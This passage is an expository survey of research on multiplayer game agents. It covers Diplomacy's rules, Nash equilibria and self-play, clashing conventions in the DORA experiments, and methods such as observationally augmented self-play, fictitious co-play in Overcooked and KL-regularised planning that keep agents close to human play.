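# Modelling human reciprocity and implicit cooperation norms in multiplayer AI agents

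## Multiplayer games, self-play and the unspoken rules people bring to them

People who play games together follow unwritten rules. They return favours, punish betrayal, infer intentions from moves and treat some actions as promises. Researchers building AI agents for multiplayer games try to capture these habits, either by training an agent on records of human play or by designing it to expect them. Much of this work uses Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players need help from rivals to do well, but the rules do not require them to repay it.

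The sample game in the official rulebook, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), includes an example of such help. In the game's spring 1902 turn, Turkey attacks Rumania and fails, because two Russian units support the defender and only one Turkish unit supports the attacker. Turkey tries again in the autumn. Austria's army in Serbia gives up its own move to support the attack, while a second Austrian army attacks Galicia to stop the Russian army there from helping the defence, and Turkey takes Rumania. The rulebook doesn't record what the players said to each other, but even if they said nothing and Austria helped unasked, Austria would have good reason to want something back. Turkey had tried to take Serbia a year earlier, and it now has armies in Rumania and Bulgaria, which both border Serbia. Austria presumably expects Turkey to leave Serbia alone or to help against Russia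 next year, though Turkey is free to do neither.

### The rules of Diplomacy

The Diplomacy board divides Europe into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each power starts with three centres (Russia has four) and may keep as many armies and fleets as it has centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn, players secretly write one order for each of their units, then all reveal them at once. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and a fleet can also convoy an army across water. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, put the average at 26 possible orders per unit, so a player with a dozen units has too many combinations for any program to list.

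All units are equally strong, and a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender. Each supporting unit adds one to the strength of the unit it helps. The support order must match the supported move exactly. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich moves to Tyrolia instead, the support is void. An attack on the supporting unit also cancels its support, unless the attack comes from the province the support is aimed at. Players cannot refuse support given to their units.

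Exact matching makes silent cooperation hard. Austria had to guess, before seeing Turkey's orders, that Turkey would attack Rumania from Bulgaria, but this was easy because Turkey had tried the same move the turn before. Either of Austria's two orders turned out to be enough for the attack to succeed, so the support from Serbia wasn't needed.

Paquette and colleagues counted how often Diplomacy players support another power's unit, and how often that support is decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. In games without messages, 14.7% of support orders went to another power, and only 7.7% of those were decisive. In games with private messages, the share going to another power was almost the same, at 14.4%, but 23.6% of those supports were decisive. They conclude that communication makes cooperation more effective. Some of the supports that weren't decisive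 in games without messages may have been signals, and the counts cannot separate these from wrong guesses about what the other power would do.

Researchers use two forms of Diplomacy. In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot send messages. In full-press Diplomacy, they negotiate in private before each turn, but their agreements are not binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues give an example of a typical full-press request in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*: "Could you support me into BUL in return?" (BUL stands for Bulgaria). By saying "in return", the player appeals to a norm of reciprocity that is not in the game's rules.

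Many games end in a draw, and the scoring system then determines each player's share. Most of the AI research uses sum-of-squares scoring, which divides the square of a player's centre count by the sum of all players' squared counts. If three players survive with 16, 10 and 8 centres, they score about 61%, 24% and 15%. Under the rival draw-size system, each would get a third. The choice of system affects how much a player can gain from a betrayal. If the player with 10 centres seizes one from the leader just before the draw, their share rises from 24% to almost 30% under sum-of-squares scoring but stays at a third under draw-size scoring.

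The seven scores always add up to one, so an agent exactly as good as its opponents should average one seventh, or 14.3%. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), like most later papers, compares agents in a 1-versus-6 test, in which one agent plays against six copies of another. A score above 14.3% means that the single agent did better than an equal share against those opponents. It may do much worse against different ones, so results that come only from games among programs may not hold in games with people.

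### Equilibrium, best response and self-play

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves in every situation a player may meet. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against given strategies of the other players. In the notation of Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, where V_i is player i's expected score, π_i is that player's strategy and π_−i stands for everyone else's, a set of strategies π is a Nash equilibrium if

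V_i(π) ≥ V_i(π′_i, π_−i) for every player i and every alternative strategy π′_i.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random a third of the time.

Self-play is a way of searching for such strategies. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, describe how it usually works. A program starts with random moves, plays against copies of itself, works out which choices would have had better results and makes those choices more often. It needs no examples of human play. With the family of algorithms behind Pluribus, the average of the strategies over all rounds of training provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

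In those games an equilibrium is all an agent needs, and the proof is short. Let u(A, B) be what the first player wins on average when the players use strategies A and B; the second player then wins −u(A, B). Suppose (A, B) and (A′, B′) are both equilibria.

- A is a best response to B, so u(A, B) ≥ u(A′, B).
- B′ is the second player's best response to A′, so it keeps the first player's winnings at least as low as B would: u(A′, B) ≥ u(A′, B′).

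Together these give u(A, B) ≥ u(A′, B′). Swapping the two equilibria in the argument gives the reverse inequality, so they have the same value. This also means that A does just as well against B′ as against B, so two players who have each found a different equilibrium can play each other without either regretting their strategy.

A similar argument shows that the agent is safe against unfamiliar opponents. B is the reply to A that leaves the first player with the lowest payoff, so the first player gets at least u(A, B) against any other strategy Y. In a balanced game u(A, B) is zero, so an agent playing A cannot lose on average. This guarantee holds whatever the opponent's habits, expectations and sense of fairness, though an agent that knows them might win by more.

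### What changes when players can help each other

The argument relied on the fact that whatever helps the opponent hurts the player. Without that, both conclusions can fail. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give payoffs for Stag Hunt. Two players who cooperate get 4 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but cooperation gives each player four times as much. An agent that learned to cooperate with copies of itself gets 0 if it then cooperates with a defector, which is less than it would get in either equilibrium.

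Players can also fail to reach an equilibrium when each follows a different, equally good one. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, the hours 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face form an equilibrium, as do 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If the first player follows the first arrangement, the second player the second and the third player the third, they end up at 12, 5 and 10. This isn't an equilibrium, since the players at 10 and 12 are only two hours apart.

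Human players avoid this trouble because they already share expectations, which an agent trained only against itself has no access to. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) take language as the clearest case, since agents that invent a way of communicating through self-play will almost certainly not invent English. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no error to correct. It has found an equilibrium, but one that people don't use. Experiments with Diplomacy support this concern.

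Having more players does not by itself cause the problem in practice. Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. Its basic strategy was computed entirely through self-play and cost about $144 in cloud computing at the prices of the time. However, poker players gain little from helping each other, whereas Diplomacy players have to cooperate. The seven scores in Diplomacy add up to a constant, so the game as a whole is zero-sum, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) makes the same point about pairs of players, and adds that the game is designed so that nobody can win without help.

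Cooperation brings a second difficulty, which exists even when a game has only one equilibrium. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player whose choices label the rows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
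| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores more than cooperating whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and it leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 3. An agent that reaches this equilibrium through self-play has searched correctly, and its low score comes from the equilibrium itself.

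Games of this kind are social dilemmas, which Leibo and colleagues define by a set of inequalities that the numbers above satisfy. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (3 > 1) and being exploited (3 > 0). It must also beat taking turns at exploiting each other, which would give each player 5 + 0 over two rounds instead of 3 + 3. Finally, players must have at least one motive to defect, either greed (5 > 3) or fear of being exploited (1 > 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, while Stag Hunt has only fear.

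Diplomacy puts its players in a similar position every turn. A player must decide whether to help a neighbour, whether to betray one who has helped, and whether that neighbour's help will be useful again. Everyone sees the orders afterwards and can respond to them.

### Learning from recorded games

The most direct way to give an agent human expectations is behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict what humans did in recorded games and then plays the moves it predicts. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human player's actual move in each position more probable. Paquette and colleagues trained their model DipNet this way on 156,468 human games. Its input includes the board and the previous turn's orders, encoded to show who supported whom and against whom, because this gives clues about alliances.

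DipNet predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when it could see the human's actual orders for the units earlier in the sequence, and 47.5% when it built on its own guesses. It got a player's full set of orders right 23.5% of the time. Without the previous turn's orders, the 61.3% figure fell only to 60.3%. The loss was larger for support orders late in the sequence, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 25.9%. Most moves seem to follow from the position on the board, and the history of favours and attacks seems to matter for fewer of them. A model can therefore score well on prediction overall and still be weak on the moves where norms matter.

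Models trained to imitate people also copy their mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues note that cloned models in chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they imitate. Cloned models don't estimate the consequences of their actions either. One may return a favour because people in similar positions did so, without estimating what it would lose by refusing.

### Convention, signal, reciprocity and implicit promise

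The unwritten rules themselves differ in kind, and an agent that has mastered one may still lack another.

A convention is one of several possible equilibria, which a group follows because its members expect each other to. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is still arguably the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). In some no-press Diplomacy games, a player proposes a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Any other impossible order would work as well if everyone understood it.

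A signal is a move or message that indicates the sender's intentions to other players. Austria's support in the opening example signalled to Turkey that Austria would rather have Turkey fight Russia than fight Austria over Serbia. Signals can also be hostile. *DipLLM* (2025), which presents a Diplomacy agent built on a language model, lists units in attacking positions as a sign of aggression.

Reciprocity means responding to behaviour in kind. It is direct when Turkey returns Austria's support or retaliates against an Austrian attack. It is indirect when Italy refuses to work with Turkey because it saw Turkey accept Austria's support and then turn on Austria, even though Turkey has never harmed Italy.

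A player makes an implicit promise when their behaviour, without words, leads others to expect certain future conduct and rely on it. Suppose Turkey pulls its armies back from Serbia, both sides leave the border empty for two years, and Austria sends its armies west against Italy. Nobody has explicitly promised anything, but the Austrian player would probably still feel betrayed if Turkey marched into Serbia, because Austria relied on Turkey's conduct when it left Serbia open.

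Of these, only convention is purely a matter of coordination. Once everyone reads the Swiss convoy as an offer of a draw, nobody gains by giving it a private meaning. Reciprocity and implicit promises have to hold even when a player would gain by defecting, as Turkey would gain a supply centre by taking Serbia. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, reserve the term "social norm" for regularities that arise in games where the players' interests partly conflict, as they do here. Signals involve both coordination and conflicting interests. Players need a shared understanding of what a move means, but a player can use that understanding to deceive, since Austria might support Turkey only to make it careless.

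Repetition makes it worthwhile to resist the temptation to defect. With the payoffs above, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 in that round, then loses 2 in every later round in which the partner answers with defection and both get 1 instead of 3. One such round cancels the gain, and a second leaves the player worse off. Tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, is the best-known rule that punishes defection in this way. The threat of punishment has no force in a final round that both players can foresee. An agent can therefore pick up a convention by finding out which equilibrium the group uses, but to understand why reciprocity is worthwhile, it must also predict how others will treat it after a betrayal and look far enough ahead to take the later losses into account.

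## Conventions, and why self-play settles on the wrong ones

An agent trained by self-play may learn an equilibrium that people don't use. To judge how much this matters in a particular game, researchers need a definition of convention and a way to check whether two conventions clash.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out David Lewis's definition. Lewis starts from a situation that recurs in a population, such as two cars meeting on a road. A regular way of behaving in that situation, such as keeping to the right, is a convention if five conditions hold and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

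1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform, as long as at least all but one do.
5. Some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, would have the same support if at least all but one followed it.

Condition 4 is stronger than Nash equilibrium, which requires only that a driver has no reason to keep left when everyone else keeps right. In a Lewis convention, each driver also wants any remaining driver on the left to keep right. Condition 5 makes conventions arbitrary, since keeping left would have worked as well.

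Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this account. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative, as an isolated society might if it believed its language was the only possible one. An agent that has only played with copies of itself is in much the same position. AI researchers usually use a looser definition, in which a convention is one equilibrium among several.

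Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, give a formal test for a clash. Let π and π′ be two equilibria, each of which assigns a strategy to every player. Take player i's strategy from π and everyone else's from π′. The two conventions are incompatible if the combination

(π_i, π′_−i)

is not an equilibrium. Driving on the left and driving on the right are incompatible in this sense. In two-player zero-sum games such a clash can't occur.

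The test is pass or fail. A combination that lowers a player's score by a hundredth of a point fails just as one that causes a head-on collision does, so researchers also measure how agents score with partners they didn't train with.

### Two allies and one supply centre

Diplomacy produces clashes like this whenever two allies attack together. Suppose a single Russian army holds Rumania without support, and the allies Austria and Turkey have armies next door, in Serbia and Bulgaria respectively. Each ally can attack Rumania or support the other's attack. If one attacks and the other supports, the attack succeeds. If both attack, both attacks fail because neither is strong enough. If both support, neither army moves and both support orders are void.

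In this example, the player who takes Rumania gets 2 points, and the ally who helped gets 1 point because Russia is weaker. Austria's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Turkey attacks | Turkey supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Austria attacks** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Austria supports** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which the players don't randomise, one for each choice of attacker. If Austria follows the convention that Turkey attacks, and Turkey follows the convention that Austria attacks, both order support and get nothing. Either would have done better by attacking, so the conventions are incompatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an everyday case with the same payoffs, in which two people are cut off during a phone call and each would rather the other paid to ring back.

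Both allies do better with either convention than with none. Without one, they might each choose at random. In the equilibrium where they do, each attacks two thirds of the time, so their orders match with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, and each averages 2/3 of a point. Under either convention, even the ally with the worse role gets 1 point.

In a real game, allies must also agree on which region to attack, and they face choices like this every turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* argues that each option may be its own stable equilibrium. If so, an agent used to one option will keep failing to coordinate with players used to another.

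### An agent that never saw a human game

Bakhtin and colleagues built DORA to find out where self-play leads in Diplomacy. It was the first no-press agent to learn the full game without human data. Its proposal network suggests sets of orders, and its value network estimates how well each player will do from a given position. On each turn of a training game, DORA takes the most promising sets of orders for every player, estimates the outcomes of different combinations, and computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn alone. It plays according to that equilibrium, apart from some random exploration. Training then moves the proposal network towards the equilibrium's probabilities and the value network towards its expected scores.

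The program can learn only from orders it considers, and the best ones may be very rare. In one position from a game against a human, Austria had more than 4 million legal sets of orders, and exactly two of them could dislodge a dangerous French army. Human players soon spotted them. DORA searches for such moves by taking a set of orders that already looks good, picking a place on the map and changing the orders of the units around it. If the best of these variations beats the current equilibrium, the program adds it to the list and recomputes the equilibrium.

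Self-play worked very well in France vs. Austria, a two-player variant of Diplomacy. DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. The variant has the same map and almost the same rules as the full game, so the number of possible orders is still enormous. But it is a two-player zero-sum game, so if the players use strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium together.

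In the full seven-player game they can. Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against three agents that had learned from human games, with one agent playing six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot combines such imitation with planning. They trained the third agent for comparison, using much the same self-play as for DORA but starting from networks trained on human games. The table shows the single agent's score, where an equal share is 14.3%.

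| One agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DipNet** | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| **SearchBot** | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| **DORA** | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| **Human-started agent** | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA among six SearchBots got less than an equal share, and one SearchBot among six DORAs got almost nothing. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays well within an equilibrium very different from the human one.

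### Could DORA simply be weak?

A simpler explanation is that DORA is a mediocre player. Diplomacy is hard to learn from scratch, and an agent that had learned it badly would also score below 14.3% against SearchBots.

The rest of the table makes it hard to believe that skill alone explains SearchBot's 1.1% score against six DORAs. When one agent is simply better than another, it takes far more than its share alone against six copies of the weaker agent, which takes almost nothing in the reverse test. For example, SearchBot scores 49.4% against six DipNets, while DipNet scores 0.8% against six SearchBots. The human-started agent scores 36.3% against six SearchBots, and SearchBot scores 0.5% in the reverse test. If DORA were that much stronger than SearchBot, it should have scored perhaps 40% against six SearchBots, but it scored 11.0%. Both agents do badly as the outsider, which suggests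 that six copies of either one gain something from being alike.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time with a different random seed, which changes only the chance events in training. The two versions should be about equally skilled, so if conventions made no difference, each would score about 14.3% against six copies of the other. If one version were better, it would score more. They scored 7.5% and 3.2%. This is the best evidence for incompatible conventions, because neither version used human data and a difference in skill can't explain why both scored below an equal share, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

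DORA scored 22.8% against six DipNets, so it can beat human-like opponents if they are weak enough. The result is less impressive because a plain imitator of human play, retrained with DORA's newer type of neural network, scored 23.4% in the same test.

The human-started agent shows how much the starting point matters. It did far better than DORA against SearchBots, yet it scored only 3.2% against six DORAs, and DORA scored only 2.2% against six copies of it. Bakhtin and colleagues had to keep it close to human play to get the best results, so they used a fixed imitation of humans to suggest orders during training and stopped training early. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates, but 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. When they let self-play change the suggestions as well, it scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates. Self-play first made the agent much stronger than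 the imitation it started from, but then seems to have moved it away from how its opponents play.

Still, weak play probably explains part of DORA's result. A version trained from scratch without the search for new orders scored 3.5% against six SearchBots, and a short period of further training with that search raised its score to 8.0%. Better tactics helped even against human-like opponents, and DORA might have improved further with more training. DORA's play also isn't exactly an equilibrium. Even in the two-player variant, a program trained to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time. The formal test for incompatible conventions therefore applies only loosely, and the scores don't show which habits clash.

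### Learning a convention from a few observations

If self-play can teach an agent to play well but not which convention to use, a little human data might supply the convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich call their version of this idea observationally augmented self-play. Their example is a self-driving car that learns in simulation to avoid crashes and then enters a society that drives on the other side of the road. The car can already drive, so it only has to learn which side to use, and a few observations of traffic should be enough.

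The agent gets a small set of records from the group it will join, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that somebody took in it. In principle, one could list every equilibrium of the game and pick the one that makes these records most probable, but in most games there are too many. Instead, Lerer and Peysakhovich add the records to ordinary self-play. Written as a loss to be minimised, the objective for player i is

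L_i = −(expected reward of player i) − λ Σ log π_i(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded actions of player i, and π_i(a | s) is the probability that the agent's strategy gives to action a in situation s. Minimising the first term alone would be ordinary self-play. The second term is behavioural cloning, and it grows whenever the agent gives a low probability to something the group really did. The number λ sets the balance between them and was 1 in the experiments. Every simulated player trains on its own share of the records, so the whole simulated group is pushed towards the real group's convention.

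Such pressure can create equilibria that the original game doesn't have. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. The natural equilibria are all A and all B. If the data force one player to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them has a reason to switch. Reducing λ to zero during training removes this risk in theory, though the experiments worked with a fixed λ.

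Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that observations help in a simpler process, in which two players take turns switching to the best response to each other's current strategy. Where this process ends depends on where it starts, and the starting points that lead to a given equilibrium are called its basin of attraction. They show that overwriting a random starting strategy with the group's recorded actions, in every situation the records cover, never moves it out of the basin of the group's convention. For at least one situation, observing the group's action also enlarges the basin.

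The theorem assumes that the process always settles down, and that the closer one player is to a convention, the closer the other's best response is to it. Driving is like this, because each extra car on the right is another reason to keep right. Under these assumptions, if one starting strategy is closer to the convention than another, it stays at least as close after every step, so it reaches the convention whenever the other does. Some observation must help, because a starting strategy that leads elsewhere can be changed to the group's convention one situation at a time until the two are identical. At some point a single change must have brought it into the basin, and observing the group in that situation would have been enough. The theorem doesn't establish how much larger the basin becomes, and it doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments.

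In the first experiment, ten simulated cars drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination reached and losing 5 for hitting another car. Across 20 runs of self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and a car from one kind of group did badly in the other. With 20 observations, two for each car, a newly trained car learned which side its group drove on. An agent that only imitated those 20 observations couldn't drive well.

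In the second experiment, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to move to that landmark. The pair needed a different symbol for each landmark, so there were 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Speakers and listeners trained in separate runs of self-play couldn't understand each other. Imitation alone was enough to train a speaker, which only had to match three landmarks to three symbols. Imitation alone failed badly for the listener, which also had to learn to move to the right place. The combined method succeeded with relatively few observations.

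The third experiment used a Stag Hunt on a grid. Each agent could collect plants worth 1 point, or both could step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. An agent that stepped on the stag alone got nothing, so hunting was unrewarding early in training, when the partner hadn't learned to hunt either. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore produced hunting partners by changing the payoffs during those partners' training, then trained new agents in the original game with records of the hunters' play. With a moderate number of records, the new agents often learned to hunt. They scored higher than agents that had trained together by self-play, so the records helped them reach a better equilibrium as well as match their partners' behavior.

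The partners in all three experiments were programs. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the partners already play some equilibrium and that nobody is tempted to defect, and they leave games with partly conflicting interests to future work. In the Rumania example, an agent might learn from a few recorded games which ally usually attacks, but those games would not help it decide whether to trust Austria once Turkey's army has moved to Rumania and left Bulgaria empty.

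Even a small set of records can be hard to collect, because each one must include the whole situation in which somebody acted. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) adds data that is easier to collect: actions recorded without the situations that led to them. A second network learns to tell the group's actions from the agent's, and the agent learns to make them indistinguishable. This rules out many strategies. With four equally common situations and two possible actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies, but if each action is known to occur half the time, only 6 remain. Choosing between those 6 still requires some full records. In each of three tasks, the method matched others that had twice as many full records, at least for some amounts of data. It can backfire if the sample of actions is too small, because the agent then learns to copy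 an unrepresentative set.

### Training with many artificial partners

Another approach uses no human data. The agent trains with partners that follow many different conventions, and may learn to adapt to any convention it meets, including a human one. Most of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup, so, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, neither gains by cheating the other.

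Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced this version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to show that agents trained by self-play coordinate badly with people. One of their five kitchens is a ring, where the cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. The self-play agents usually expected only one direction for each part of the task. People had no fixed preference, and the agents kept bumping into them until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues compared these agents with one trained alongside a behavioural clone of human players. They recorded about 16 human games per kitchen, and used some to build this clone and the rest to build a separate simulated human for testing. In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with the clone scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as high as the best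 of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents.

Unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich, Carroll and colleagues use human data only to create a training partner that imitates people, and then let the agent learn its own response to that partner. Their reason is that people make mistakes and may not be playing an equilibrium.

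In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a pool of partners instead of a clone of itself, a method they call fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, using different random seeds so that the agents might settle on different conventions. They saved each agent at the start of training, roughly halfway through and at the end, which gave 96 partners of varying skill. A new agent then learned the best response to the whole pool. The partners no longer changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

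In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learns together, or with a human clone as a partner. Participants also preferred playing with the fictitious co-play agent. One participant said that some agents knew to move around people, while "others seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The comparison with the agent trained with a human clone may overstate the advantage of fictitious co-play, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and likewise used only part of them for the clone.

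Most of the benefit seems to have come from practice with clumsy partners, so variety in conventions may not be what helped. When Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained partners, leaving 32 skilled agents with different seeds, deliveries with a simulated human partner fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. With a partner that moved at random, they fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Increasing the number of agents from 4 to 32 mattered less, raising deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and going up to 128 added almost nothing.

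Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, similarly conclude that the original game is unsuitable for measuring coordination with strangers. They mixed situations that an unfamiliar partner might bring about into self-play, and found that failures with new partners come largely from meeting unfamiliar situations and less from problems of coordination. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation for their own results in 2019 but thought it unlikely. *OvercookedV2* introduces a new version of the game, which includes tasks in which partners must work out a shared system while they play.

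Conventions still play some part in Overcooked, however. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that people follow several conventions in the game. The one that self-play finds led to good behaviour in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. An agent trained to handle several conventions was the only one in the study to score above the average that people reached with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Unfamiliar situations may cause most failures in Overcooked, and clashing conventions the rest. That would make Overcooked a poor guide to Diplomacy, where two equally trained versions of DORA did badly against each other.

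### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Carroll and colleagues also suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to play in many kitchens, which could force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, first in a small game where two agents earn points by standing on different target squares. In a fixed layout, self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that has learned the opposite. If the squares and starting positions change every game, no such rule works for long. An agent trained by self-play on changing layouts scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never seen, where a perfect partner would have scored 0.955. An agent trained by fictitious co-play coped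 with new partners in its training layout but failed when the squares moved.

Jha and colleagues then trained Overcooked agents on randomly generated kitchens. People scored higher with these agents than with agents trained on varied partners, and rated them as better partners than every other kind of agent. Jha and colleagues conclude that the agents learned general norms of cooperation without any human data.

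*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the environment doesn't remove conventions. In a task where two agents must choose the same goal out of two, agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. In Overcooked, agents trained separately on changing kitchens still behaved differently in the same situation. When standing just below a pot with an onion, some tended to use that pot, while others tended to walk left.

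Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They used changing kitchens to train a pool of partners and then to train a new agent with that pool. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. In a study with 73 people and six kinds of agent, it scored highest, ahead of fictitious co-play and Jha and colleagues' method, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had never seen the two standard kitchens used in the study, though the fictitious co-play agent had trained in them.

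Agents trained without human data can clearly play this game well with people, but they often score lower with human partners than with other agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found this in a study with 40 people and attributes it to their uneven experience of the game. Results with artificial partners also depend on how those partners were produced. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), fictitious co-play performed worse when the test partners came from a different procedure, while agents trained with partners that had human-like limits on perception and movement did not. The planned study with people will check whether rankings from tests among agents stay the same with human partners.

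A pool of self-play agents also contains only strategies that earn the game's reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every agent in the pool makes it. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent trained by fictitious co-play spoils it. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners if people approach a task in ways that the task's reward doesn't capture.

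They also warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large pool. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a few partners are enough to cover both directions. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's language game, a pool of 32 speakers, each with a randomly chosen language, would contain the group's language less than 0.5% of the time. An agent could still succeed if it learned to work out a partner's language during play, but it would need time and a partner willing to put up with its early mistakes, and Diplomacy players may not get either. DORA scored below an equal share against SearchBots, and two separately trained versions did badly against each other, so a pool of such agents might have to be very large before it included anything close to human play.

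## Staying close to human play while planning

Agents that learn without human data may end up far from human conventions, while those that only imitate people play worse than the people they imitate. A third approach lets the agent plan its own moves but penalises it for straying from an imitation of human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version for Diplomacy called piKL. Bakhtin and colleagues then extended it to train Diplodocus, which came first in a no-press Diplomacy tournament with 62 people.

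In this work, researchers define "human-like" narrowly, by how often a model's most probable move matches the one a person made in recorded games the model hasn't seen. In Diplomacy, they compare orders unit by unit and weight them equally, so an order that returns a favour counts no more than one that moves an army up from the rear.

### Why imitation is not enough, even as a starting point

Jacob and colleagues use chess to show that a program trained to imitate people can play worse than they do. Each program in the Maia family imitates online chess players within one band of ratings. The strongest version imitates players rated between 1900 and 1999, but it plays clearly below their level in everything except very fast games. In those games, people have little time to plan and rely more on intuition, which seems to be easier to imitate.

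Planning also helps a model predict strong players' moves. When Jacob and colleagues added a search of possible future moves to Maia, its accuracy at predicting these players rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. For players rated around 1100, who presumably plan less, it rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%. When they let the search depart too far from Maia's imitation of human play, accuracy for the stronger players fell to 52.4%, below that of imitation alone.

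Another approach is to train an agent to imitate human players and then improve it through self-play. The DORA experiments included an agent trained this way, and it scored worse against human-like opponents as self-play went on. Jacob and colleagues found that it also predicted people poorly, matching 37.8% of human orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA, which had never seen a human game. Imitation just sets the starting point for self-play. After that, the agent is trained only to increase its reward, and nothing keeps it close to human play.

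### Reward minus a penalty

piKL keeps up the pull towards human play for as long as the agent plans. It uses an anchor policy, written τ, which is a behavioural clone of human players. In each position, τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, where an action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders. The agent's own policy is π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far π is from τ:

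D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)],

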